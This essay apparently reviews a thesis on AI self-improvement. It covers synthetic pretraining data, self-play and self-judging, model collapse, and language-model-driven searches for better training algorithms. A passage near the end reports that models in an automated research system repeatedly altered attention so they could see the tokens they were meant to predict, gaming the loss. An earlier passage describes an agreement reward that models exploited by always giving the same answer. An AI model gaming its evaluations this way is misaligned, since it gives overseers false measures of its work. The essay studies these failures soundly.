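On average, SBP beats repetition but not additional human text. Whether it improves on what existing human data "provide", as P2 requires, also depends on how well the baseline uses that data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) criticizes earlier work on scarce data for never tuning regularization, the measures that keep a model from fitting its training text too closely. It also gets better results from the same data by combining several models (ensembling). Yang kept the comparison clean by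 using the same training settings for the baseline and SBP, but settings tuned for 20 repetitions might have raised the baseline's scores and reduced SBP's advantage.

The synthesizer learned only from the fixed collection, but the embedding model that found the pairs, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, had been trained by other developers on other data. The embedding model only identified similar documents, so it couldn't pass on sentences or facts directly, but the pairs it found determined what the synthesizer learned. The training signal therefore isn't entirely the system's own. Yang acknowledges the embedding model's influence and suggests using the pretrained model's internal activations instead, which others have done at a much smaller scale but no one has yet tried with SBP.

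The comparison also leaves out much of the compute. Yang's slides describe it as "same (training) compute", but this counts only the final training run. SBP first needs a complete pretraining run to create the synthesizer's starting point, so it uses at least twice as much compute as the baseline. Writing the synthetic text took another 2,500, 4,200 and 8,400 hours on Nvidia B200 chips in the three experiments. Yang also gives 155 million CPU hours for the similarity search over 60 million documents, which may be a misprint because it would mean more than two hours per document.

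A developer could spend the extra computing power on a larger model instead. Yang trained a 6B model on the short run's 10 billion human tokens, with no synthetic text, for the same 200 billion tokens in total. It beat the 3B baseline by 2.69 points, slightly more than SBP's 2.32. Doubling the model's size roughly doubles the computing power needed to train on each token, so the two options need similar amounts before counting synthesis. But the 3B model takes less computing power to use after training, and the long run with the 6B model suggests that developers can combine the two approaches. P2 doesn't mention computing power, so none of this disqualifies SBP, but the improvement isn't worth the computing power it takes unless human text is scarcer.

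P2 also requires "continued improvement", and Yang ran only one round. In a second round, the improved model would become the synthesizer and write new text to help train a third model. It might write more accurate documents than the first synthesizer, but the errors in Yang's experiments fell because of more human text and a larger model, not because of an earlier round of SBP. The second synthesizer would also learn from the same pairs of human documents as the first, so it might have little new to learn.

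In the last chapter of the thesis, Yang writes that "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite." In the short training run, however, AI data beyond 75 billion tokens added little accuracy. SBP therefore meets the first half of P2, except for its embedding model, and one successful round only begins to meet the second half.

### Getting more from scarce text

Later work has looked for better ways to expand a small collection. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. They tuned the baseline's learning rate, number of repetitions and regularization, which avoids one of the doubts about Yang's comparison. The baseline reached a loss of 3.55 on unseen web text. Adding 32 rephrased versions of every document lowered the loss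 to 3.41, and perplexity from about 35 to 30. The researchers estimate that the baseline would need 1.48 times as much human text to do equally well.

Kim and colleagues got more from the same number of generated texts by joining them into long "megadocs". One method puts all the rephrased versions of a document before the original, which raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. They suspect that the order matters because rephrased versions usually leave out details, so predicting the original from them is a harder and more useful exercise. The other method cuts the original into pieces and inserts at each cut an explanation of how the next part follows from what came before, which raised the figure to 1.80. The gains from simple rephrasing leveled off at about 32 versions, while both megadoc methods showed fewer signs of leveling off.

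These experiments don't meet P2, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote all the synthetic text. It is far larger than the models being trained and had learned from much more data. Kim and colleagues used it because a generator trained on as little text as those models couldn't have followed instructions. They argue that distillation doesn't account for all the gains, partly because more capable students benefited more, and they expect the methods to work at a larger scale for a model that generates its own text. They are less confident about the synthetic explanations, which may pass on more of the generator's ability than rephrasing does.

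*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) keeps Yang's ban on distillation. Its method, SynPro, generates text that stays faithful to a limited human collection and takes account of the model being trained. The main tests used a 400-million-parameter model with a tenth of the text that would normally be best for its training budget, and another test used a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that models have underused human text rather than exhausted it. This agrees with Yang's result and means that a shortage of new documents need not stop improvement immediately.

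### Starting with no human text

All these methods begin with documents that people wrote, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a system that begins with random weights and no documents. A generator model writes short programs that output sequences of bytes. A second model, the learner, trains to predict the next byte. The generator trains by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. This favors sequences at the edge of what the learner can do, since sequences it already predicts perfectly or can't learn from would do little to move its weights in that direction.

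The learner's loss on natural data fell predictably as the system used more computing power, including over more rounds of self-play. The learner could also learn new tasks from examples in its context without changing its weights. A program's output has structure, unlike the random documents in Yang's five-token thought experiment, and some of what a model learns from that output evidently carries over to natural data.

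This system satisfies the first half of P2 more fully than SBP does, and it improves over repeated rounds. But, like a program that learned a board game purely from self-play, it doesn't clearly fit A2. Falling loss on natural data shows only that the learner improves on its own earlier performance. To meet the second half of P2, self-play would have to add something to a model that had already learned from human text. It might strengthen general skills such as following a pattern, but running arbitrary programs wouldn't teach the model facts such as who wrote a book or what a drug does.

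## What limits learning from self-generated signals

A more general objection to P2 is that a model can't gain information by reading its own output. Everything it writes comes from its weights, which came from its training data, so training on the output seems to add nothing.

### What information theory rules out

Let W be some fact about the world, X the documents people have written about it, and Y whatever a model writes after training on X. The mutual information I(X; W) measures how much X reveals about W. By the data processing inequality, if Y depends on W only through X, then

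I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Suppose the only logbook that named the Orion's first captain burned, and the surviving documents contain no clues to the name. A model could not recover the name by rewriting those documents, no matter how many times it did so.

But the inequality doesn't account for computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a training algorithm, both short, and ended up with superhuman play and megabytes of weights. By the usual measures of information it learned almost nothing, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the best moves from the rules. A learner with limited computing power can know the rules and still be unable to work out how to play well.

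Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. They measured it on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule updates it at every step based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They gave a language model a row of 64 cells and had it predict the row 48 steps later.

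- Under rule 15, the model quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little to learn.
- Under rule 30, it made no progress, because the result looked random to it.
- Under rule 54, its loss kept falling as training went on, since the result was complex but partly predictable.

The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run. So computation can turn a simple input into something worth learning from, but only some computations do. EntiGraph's results are consistent with this because the connections it wrote out were already implicit in the books.

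The inequality also does not apply when Y is connected to W other than through X. For example, a laboratory measurement or a web search can add a fact that no training document contained.

To improve by training on generated text, a model needs something to select the better outputs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a new model trained only to reproduce an old one's outputs will match the old one if training works perfectly. If training works imperfectly, the new model will differ, but there is no reason to expect it to be better.

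### The gap between judging and writing

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 270 right answers and 140 wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are right. If the model trains on them and learns to answer the same way, its accuracy could rise from 30% to about 66% without anyone giving it the correct answers.

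If a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

accuracy after selection = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Filtering a model's answers with a judge raises their accuracy only if the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are right. A judge that accepts half of all answers at random keeps about 150 right and 350 wrong, so accuracy stays at about 30%. If the judge accepts 60% of the right answers but 80% of the wrong ones, because the model's mistakes happen to look convincing, accuracy falls to about 24%.

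The model can be its own judge as long as it judges better than it writes. This is plausible for many tasks. For example, checking that a number solves an equation is easier than finding the number. It is less plausible for an essay on a subject the model misunderstands, because the misunderstanding would affect both the writing and the judging.

A fixed judge can bring a large gain in the first round of selection and none afterwards. If the judge in the example still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in the second round, accuracy rises from 66% to about 90%. But the wrong answers in the training data are the ones the judge missed. If the model learns to make only those mistakes, the judge will accept every answer in the second round, and accuracy will stay at 66%.

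Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was generally stronger where checks were more reliable. They describe this as a qualitative pattern and did not measure it. They rank proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by running code and tests, then learned judges, then a model's own confidence or consistency.

### Fixed rules and known answers

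In AlphaZero's self-play, people supplied the rules, which determined the legal moves and the winner, and the program produced all the games. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the games stayed usefully difficult. The rules also never awarded a win to the wrong side. But the method has a narrow scope, because few tasks outside games have rules that settle every result. Formal mathematics is an exception, and Chen and colleagues note that a model can practice there indefinitely without its proof checker ever accepting a false proof.

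For most other tasks, people also have to supply problems and answers. STaR (2022) has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and repeats. RL with a verifier uses the same information. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8% on coding and math benchmarks, while a version trained by RL on 57,000 curated problems averaged 48.6%.

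Such checks are reliable but incomplete. A model can guess the right answer after bad reasoning, and a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Even a sound reward doesn't guarantee stable training. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin in which a model's coding accuracy rose during RL and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero, although the reward was a genuine test of the code. Penalties like elastic weight consolidation did not prevent the collapse.

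### Tasks the model sets itself

Curated problems take effort to produce, and a strong enough model will find them all easy. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own problems and used a Python interpreter to check them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits several examples, which the interpreter then tests on examples the model hasn't seen.

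Training repeats four steps:

1. The model looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a different one. The first example it sees is a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. The interpreter runs the new program twice. It rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The same model tries to solve the problem several times, and the interpreter checks its answers.
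4. RL rewards the model for correct answers and also for writing a good problem. A problem earns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the share of successful attempts.

A problem that the model solves in 2 of 8 attempts scores 0.75, and one it solves in 6 of 8 scores 0.25. This scoring favors problems that are hard but still solvable.

| Model | Coding | Math | Average of the two |
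|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| CodeR1, trained on 12,000 curated coding problems | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 curated problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |

The model trained on its own problems had the best average of the 7B models compared, although three of the four models trained on curated math problems beat it at math. The gain was smaller for a 3B model (5.7 points) and larger for a 14B model (13.2 points). Coding practice improved math by a striking amount, but some of that improvement probably reflects ability the model already had. Before training, it was worse at math than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, whose instruction-tuned version scored 37.0% without any of this training.

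*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) used pass@k to test whether Absolute Zero adds ability. The trained 3B and 7B models did better than the originals with few attempts per problem but worse with many. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern for ordinary RL, but in this study the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues also argue that the method can never produce a solution to which the original model gives zero probability. This is a weak limit because almost no text has a probability of exactly zero.

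The problems got harder during training, but the model's outputs became less varied, which leaves less to select from. How long such training keeps helping seems to depend on the task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching. The second round improved its two model sizes by 4.93% and 1.64% on average, and later rounds brought little or no further gain. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that works with images raised its visual math score from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five rounds.

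### The model's own judgment as reward

No program can check whether an essay is persuasive or advice is wise. The 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models* introduced a method in which a model grades its own responses. People supply some prompts at the start, and training makes the model's highest-scoring response to each prompt more likely and its lowest-scoring one less likely.

A model that grades its own work is likely to miss its own mistakes, because the same weights produce the work and grade it. Chen and colleagues report a finding by Tan and others that rewards tied to a model's confidence give too much credit to confident mistakes. In the selection formula, b is then highest for the errors the model is most likely to repeat. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The change between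 versions fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

A separate judge doesn't remove the limit if it stays fixed, since the model eventually learns everything that the judge can distinguish. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to get past this by training the judge along with the model. One copy of the model, the challenger, learns to write tasks that the other copy, the solver, does badly on. The solver learns to get high scores from the judge. If the judge then learned from its own scores, it would only become more certain of its existing views. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of the way it was produced:

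- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practiced answering.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

For each pair, the judge's loss is

loss = −log σ(J(better answer) − J(worse answer))

where J is the judge's score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the judge scores the better answer further above the worse one.

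J-Zero beat earlier methods by an average of 4.2 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on those without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two. This result is limited as evidence for P2, partly because the judge was a reward model that other developers had already trained, so it included outside judgments from the start. The ranking rules also hold only on average, because splitting up a simple question can make the answer worse. If that happened often, the judge would learn to score complicated answers higher.

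### Agreement among samples

R-Zero (2025) also has a model write its own problems, but it treats the model's most common answer as the correct one. This works when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of the attempts at a problem are right and no wrong answer exceeds 15%, a vote among enough attempts will nearly always be right. But if 45% of the attempts make the same mistake, the vote will usually be wrong, and training will reinforce the mistake. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tries to keep R-Zero's problems sensible by showing the model a few human examples when it writes them.

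In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards, agreement and correctness, in a system like Absolute Zero, where a model writes programs and predicts their outputs. With the agreement reward, an answer that appeared in k of 16 attempts earned k/16, whether or not it was right. They also switched off the filter that rejects programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice. They ran these tests in Python and in a small artificial language in which every program has one definite output. The table gives a range where they ran two versions of a condition.

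| Reward for answers | Filter on tasks | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 14% | 53% |
| Correctness | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correctness | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the model learned nearly as much from agreement between answers as from their correctness, probably because right answers to a well-defined problem match each other and wrong ones usually don't.

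With the filter off, the Python programs included many whose output depended on something arbitrary, such as the order in which Python listed a set. Even the correctness reward was useless for those. The agreement reward did worse, and within about 200 training steps the model was earning almost the full reward with almost no right answers. It had learned to give the same answer every time, which is the easiest way to agree with itself. Under GRPO, training then stops because every attempt gets the same reward. The agreement reward also failed in the artificial language, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause.

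When the filter let through only 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests did not collapse until the filter let through many more, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more for stability than the choice of reward. The successful runs with agreement therefore still depended on outside help, because the interpreter was used to select questions worth answering, although it gave the model no information about which answers were right.

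### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated text can damage a model even when no reward is involved. In 2024, Shumailov and others showed in *Nature* that when each new model is trained on the previous model's output, the models lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually degenerate.

Suppose 1 of 100 documents mentions a rare disease. A model learns this share exactly and writes 100 new documents, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. The chance that none of the new documents mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can bring the disease back. If the process continues long enough, the disease has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of ending up in every document.

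Gerstgrasser and others replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse comes from throwing the real data away, and that developers can avoid it by adding the synthetic data to the real data. In the example, the original 100 documents would stay in the collection, so the disease could never vanish. Each new batch would also be a smaller share of the collection than the one before. The tenth would make up only an eleventh, so a chance fluctuation in it would have little effect.

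The share of real documents keeps shrinking under this policy, and it might seem that collapse must come eventually. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model to show why it need not. In round t, real data gets a weight of αₜ, which reduces the distance between the model's distribution and the real one by a factor of 1 − αₜ. The share of the original error left after t rounds is

βₜ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₜ)

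If the weights of real data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/(t + 1). The error approaches zero even though the weight of real data does too. If the weights shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below 1/2, so half of the error remains. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier claim by Zenil that models degenerate whenever the share of outside data approaches zero, but Zenil and colleagues now consider such a condition too strong. The simple model leaves out sampling noise and training errors, so developers can't use it to work out how much real data an actual system needs.

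Selecting among the model's outputs is another defense against collapse. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fu and others with a proof that self-verification prevents collapse. According to the selection formula, this should help only where the model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a self-training loop with no outside input degrades, but that no practical system has to run that way. Yang's SBP, for example, keeps the human documents in its training data. Chen and colleagues say nobody has established how little outside input is enough. They also describe a narrower kind of collapse in systems that set their own tasks, where the model settles on the few kinds of problem that earn a reward and runs out of new things to learn.

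### What "self-generated" can mean under P2

P2 requires the system to generate its own training signal. On a strict reading, the signal includes the judgment of each answer, so a system doesn't qualify if it relies on rules or tests that people wrote. On a loose reading, the system only has to produce the tasks and the attempts, and something else may check them.

| Source of the signal | What comes from outside | Strict reading | Loose reading |
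|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in a game | The rules | No | Yes |
| Attempts at problems with known answers | The problems and answers | No | In part |
| Absolute Zero | The Python interpreter | No | Yes |
| J-Zero | The judge's earlier training | No | Yes |
| Agreement without a filter | Nothing after pretraining | Yes | Yes |

The case for the strict reading is that the check determines the direction of training. Without a check, training went wrong within a few hundred steps in the agreement experiments. A system that depends on human-written tests can also improve only at what people thought to test, and P2 is supposed to end that kind of dependence.

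A check supplies very little of the information a model learns from. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, or about 0.88 bits if 30% of answers are right, while a stronger model's worked solution can run to thousands of tokens. Yang banned teachers because they can supply the improvement themselves, which a checker that only accepts or rejects can't do.

Yang comes close to the strict reading when introducing the SBP experiment, saying that true self-improvement requires "no stronger teacher and no new information from the environment". But even this wording may allow a Python interpreter. A program's output follows from its code and the rules of the language, which the model saw in pretraining, so running the program mainly adds reliable computation. A web search or a laboratory experiment would break the condition because it brings in facts about the world. That seems an odd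 restriction for a system that, under P1, should keep acquiring knowledge.

The strict reading also makes P2 very hard to satisfy. P2 requires continued improvement, and the only source in the table that the strict reading allows is unfiltered agreement, which collapsed. Methods such as SBP could still qualify, but only as long as computation can extract something new from existing data.

The loose reading is more useful, provided it separates general rules from answers to particular problems. A set of 57,000 problems with answers is still human training data, and people have to write more once the model has learned it, whereas a single interpreter can check as many problems as a model can invent. On this reading, Absolute Zero satisfies the first half of P2. It also did better on average than models trained on curated problems, but the evidence for continued improvement is limited. On tasks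 like those in training, the 3B model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving.

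## Letting the system design its learning algorithm

Absolute Zero's model invented its own problems, but people chose to train it on them with reinforcement learning, and they also chose the reward, optimizer and learning rate. Under P3, the system makes such decisions itself.

### What there is to choose

Suppose a system has to train a small model to solve math problems. The narrowest choice is a setting such as the learning rate, which SEAL's model already picked from a menu. The system can also choose the mix of training data, although in Yang's formula the data belong to the training signal, so this choice falls between P2 and P3. It can change the objective, for example by rewarding short correct answers more than long ones, or replace the optimizer or the architecture. The broadest choice is the whole procedure, such as fine-tuning, then RL, then averaging the weights of two of the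 resulting models.

In each case the system is looking for

best algorithm = argmax over a in A of score(a(training_signal))

where A is the set of algorithms that the search can reach. Finding out a single score means training a model, which can take hours. Over the past decade, A has grown from short lists of parts to nearly anything a program can express, but people have gone on choosing the score.

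### Searches within fixed limits

In neural architecture search, a program looks for a good network design. In 2017, Zoph and Le used RL to train one network to write descriptions of other networks, with each described network's accuracy after training as the reward. People had listed the parts it could use. If a network has 10 layers and each can be one of 5 operations, there are 5¹⁰ possible designs, or nearly 10 million, but none of them contains an operation outside the list.

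AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, used much smaller parts. Each candidate was a short program with one section to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to update the memory using the right answer. All three sections started empty. An evolutionary search repeatedly copied a good program and made a random change, such as adding an instruction that multiplies two vectors. It eventually rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. People had built very few assumptions into the space of possible programs, but nearly all the programs in it are useless, so the search was practical only for tiny image tasks.

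Other researchers have searched for optimizers. Plain gradient descent changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ − ηg

where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. One approach is to train a second network to calculate the step, which requires gradients through the training process itself. Another is to search over formulas. In 2023, a program search at Google found an optimizer called Lion, whose main rule is

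θ ← θ − η · sign(βm + (1 − β)g)

where m is a running average of past gradients and β sets how much it counts. Every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradients determine only the direction.

In 2025, Oh and others at Google DeepMind applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Normally a person writes the rule that turns an agent's rewards into changes to its weights. They instead used a network that takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to train toward. Many agents learned to play games with this rule while an outer loop adjusted it to increase their rewards. A rule learned on Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games it hadn't trained on. People still fixed the form of the rule's inputs and outputs and the method the outer loop used to improve it.

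Yang considers such methods effective within their own areas. But they either search a space that people defined in advance or need gradients to pass through the whole pipeline, which makes it hard to find techniques outside that space or to work on full training systems. A language model removes much of this restriction because it can propose any change that words or code can describe. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), for example, people supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a test that scores each version. Gemini models read earlier high-scoring versions and propose edits, and the system saves the better results in a database for later prompts.

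### How the thesis's system works

The thesis's experiment on P3 comes from *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In earlier studies, Si had asked human researchers to carry out research ideas from language models, and many of the ideas looked convincing but didn't work. The new system therefore runs every idea:

1. A language model, the ideator, reads the baseline training code and describes a change to it in words.
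2. A language model, usually the same one, writes the change as an edit to the code. It makes ten attempts in parallel and can revise each one twice if it doesn't fit the existing code. The system uses the first edit that fits.
3. A scheduler finds free GPUs and starts the training run.
4. The score goes back to the ideator. If the code crashes, the idea gets no valid score.

The researchers set two tasks, with no limits on the kind of change.

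- In the math task, the model had to improve on GRPO for training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a set of competition problems. The score was the highest validation accuracy the model reached during a fixed training time.
- In the pretraining task, it had to speed up the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. During the search, every run lasted 25 minutes and the score was 1/loss. The researchers timed only the best result under the contest's conditions.

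Before any search, they ran 50 ideas from each of three models. On the pretraining task, about nine in ten of the Claude models' ideas ran successfully. But writing working code was a constraint on the math task, where 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code and only 42% when GPT-5 did. A good idea can therefore fail just because no model managed to implement it.

### The search, line by line

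The search takes a batch size N, a number of rounds T, and the baseline's score β.

1. Ask the model for N ideas.
2. Run them all and record each idea with its score. Then repeat steps 3 to 11 for T rounds.
3. Set the exploitation rate a for this round. It starts at 50% and rises later.
4. Pool the ideas and scores from all earlier rounds.
5. Pick out the ideas that scored above β.
6. Reserve aN/100 places in the new batch, rounded down, for variants of good ideas. The remaining places are for new ideas.
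7. Show the model the ideas from step 5 and ask for variants that combine their strengths.
8. Draw a random sample from all the earlier ideas, as large as the model's context allows.
9. Show the model this sample and ask for completely different ideas.
10. Put the variants and the new ideas together.
11. Run the batch and record the scores.
12. After the last round, return every idea with its score.

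With 80 ideas per round, the ideator first writes 40 variants and 40 new ideas. If the share of variants, a, later rises to 75%, it writes 60 variants and 20 new ideas. The threshold β is fixed, so on the math task an idea that scores 49% still counts as good even after another has scored 69%. The ideator's weights are also fixed, so the results affect its later ideas only through its prompt.

### What the search found

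Si and colleagues ran the search separately with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Each model produced 500 ideas for the math task and 800 for pretraining.

| | Math accuracy | Time to train GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human math score comes from a graduate course at Stanford that assigned students the same task with the same training time. The human pretraining record is from December 2025, and contestants had been improving on each other's code since 2024.

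Sonnet produced the best math result by simplifying GRPO. A model may change between writing an answer and training on it, so GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. It also clips this ratio to keep the model from moving too far. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5, and a typical limit of 1.2 stops training from raising the probability further. Sonnet found that training worked better without the ratio or the clipping, using only the comparison of each answer's reward with the group's average. It then tuned the settings and reached 69.4% in round 2.

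Opus produced the best pretraining result in round 9. It combined several changes to the architecture with new settings, and it tested a running average of the weights during training instead of the final weights. This lowered the loss after 25 minutes from 3.255 to 3.141.

Only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search continued, while Sonnet and GPT-5 leveled off early. Yang had hoped for continued gains like those from budget forcing, which makes a model think longer, but the gains from budget forcing also leveled off, after about six added "Wait"s. With GPT-5 and the same total number of ideas, the search still did better from the second batch onward than asking for independent ideas and keeping the best.

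A language model classified each idea as a change of settings if the existing code already had an option for it, or as an algorithmic change if it needed new code. Between 59% and 96% of the ideas were algorithmic, depending on the task and the model that proposed them. Algorithmic ideas were riskier, as GPT-5's pretraining results show. Its algorithmic ideas had an average loss of 3.894, much worse than the 3.254 for its changes of settings, but its best idea was algorithmic.

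The 69.4% result counted as a change of settings, and Sonnet's best algorithmic idea reached 67.4%. If that classification was right, the baseline code already included the simpler objective as an option. Sonnet would then have *determined* the learning algorithm, as the thesis's P3 requires, without *designing* one, as the slides require. Opus's pretraining result is better evidence of design, but its loss of 3.141 was only slightly better than the 3.147 Opus reached with its best change of settings.

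Some proposals resembled ideas in research papers from the previous three months, although the models couldn't search the literature. For example, Opus proposed mixing each token's representation with those of the few tokens before it, much like a technique called canon layers. Si and colleagues did not assess whether any of the ideas were new. Yang writes that the search improved settings and algorithms but did "not yet discover fundamentally new methods".

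### How far to trust the scores

The table reports scores on the same validation data that the search used to select ideas. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the selected idea look better than it is. If 500 ideas were equally good, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would appear about 3 points better than it really was. That couldn't explain a gain of 21.4 points, but it could easily explain the 0.6-point lead over the best student. The student's score is also the highest of many, but probably of fewer. Taking the highest accuracy within each training run adds another upward bias. A separate test set would have removed both biases.

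During early development, the models also repeatedly cheated by changing the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that draws on other tokens, so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. A model that can see the next token gets a very low loss without learning anything about language. The researchers fixed this by freezing the evaluation settings and having the final model predict one token at a time, so that later tokens weren't available. For the math task, they put the validation code in a file that the system couldn't change. In the thesis, Yang calls the resulting measures "unhackable", which is too strong because closing the known leaks doesn't rule out others.

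Nobody tested the ideas on larger models or other data, so they may work only for a 25-minute run or this particular math set. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, whose gains carried over only inconsistently to other games. But transfer matters more here, because a recipe for a 124-million-parameter model is useful for self-improvement mainly if it also helps train much larger models.

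### Training the ideator

Si and colleagues also tried replacing search with RL, which changes the ideator's weights. They had Qwen3-30B propose 256 ideas at a time for the math task and 128 for pretraining, then trained it with GRPO on the ideas' scores. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of 0.

| | Average reward before | Average reward after | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.253 | 0.343 | No clear upward trend |
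| Pretraining | 0.194 | 0.246 | No clear upward trend |

The average could have risen even if the ideas had not improved. If every math idea that ran had scored 0.48, the same as the unchanged baseline, the average would have risen from 0.253 to 0.343 as the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71%. On pretraining, where the baseline scores about 0.307, the share would only have to rise from 63% to 80% to account for the increase.

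The model moved toward safe, simple ideas. At the start, 51 of its 128 pretraining ideas either swapped one standard normalization layer for another or averaged the weights over time. That number rose to 119 by the end. The model also wrote much less reasoning before each idea, probably because ideas with long reasoning more often failed to run.

The reward favors this behavior. Suppose a safe idea always runs and earns 0.31, while an ambitious one earns 0.35 when it runs, which is only 30% of the time. The ambitious idea earns 0.105 on average, so GRPO pushes the model away from it, although a researcher looking for one breakthrough would prefer it. Yue and colleagues had found a similar pattern in ordinary RL, which raised the success rate of single attempts but not of many attempts taken together. Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and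 penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear gains in short trials.

A different RL method may do better. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports lower losses than ordinary RL on the nanoGPT speedrun within the same time budget. Its agent likewise only proposes changes, and a separate frontier model writes the code. The comparison was with ordinary RL, so it doesn't show whether training the agent works better than searching with a fixed one.

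### Agents that run their own experiments

In the thesis's system, the ideator follows a fixed cycle and reads what the search algorithm selects. More recent agents decide which experiments to run, when to repeat them and what to conclude.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of such work in the spring. The company let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and mainly allows changes to the optimizer, initial weights and settings. After about 10,000 runs, Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

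Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the company tested 18 models without internet access in August. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after nearly nine days and closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. To claim a record, an agent had to train the recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't choose, and a program it couldn't edit checked the average loss. This protects much better against lucky results than taking the best of several hundred single runs.

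Most of the models found similar ideas, and their results differed mainly because of how they tested them. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after a single run or after a crash they had caused themselves. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments, removed parts of the recipe that no longer helped, and retried old failures after the recipe had changed. Fable tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. But no model invented a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is because of the speedrun or the models.

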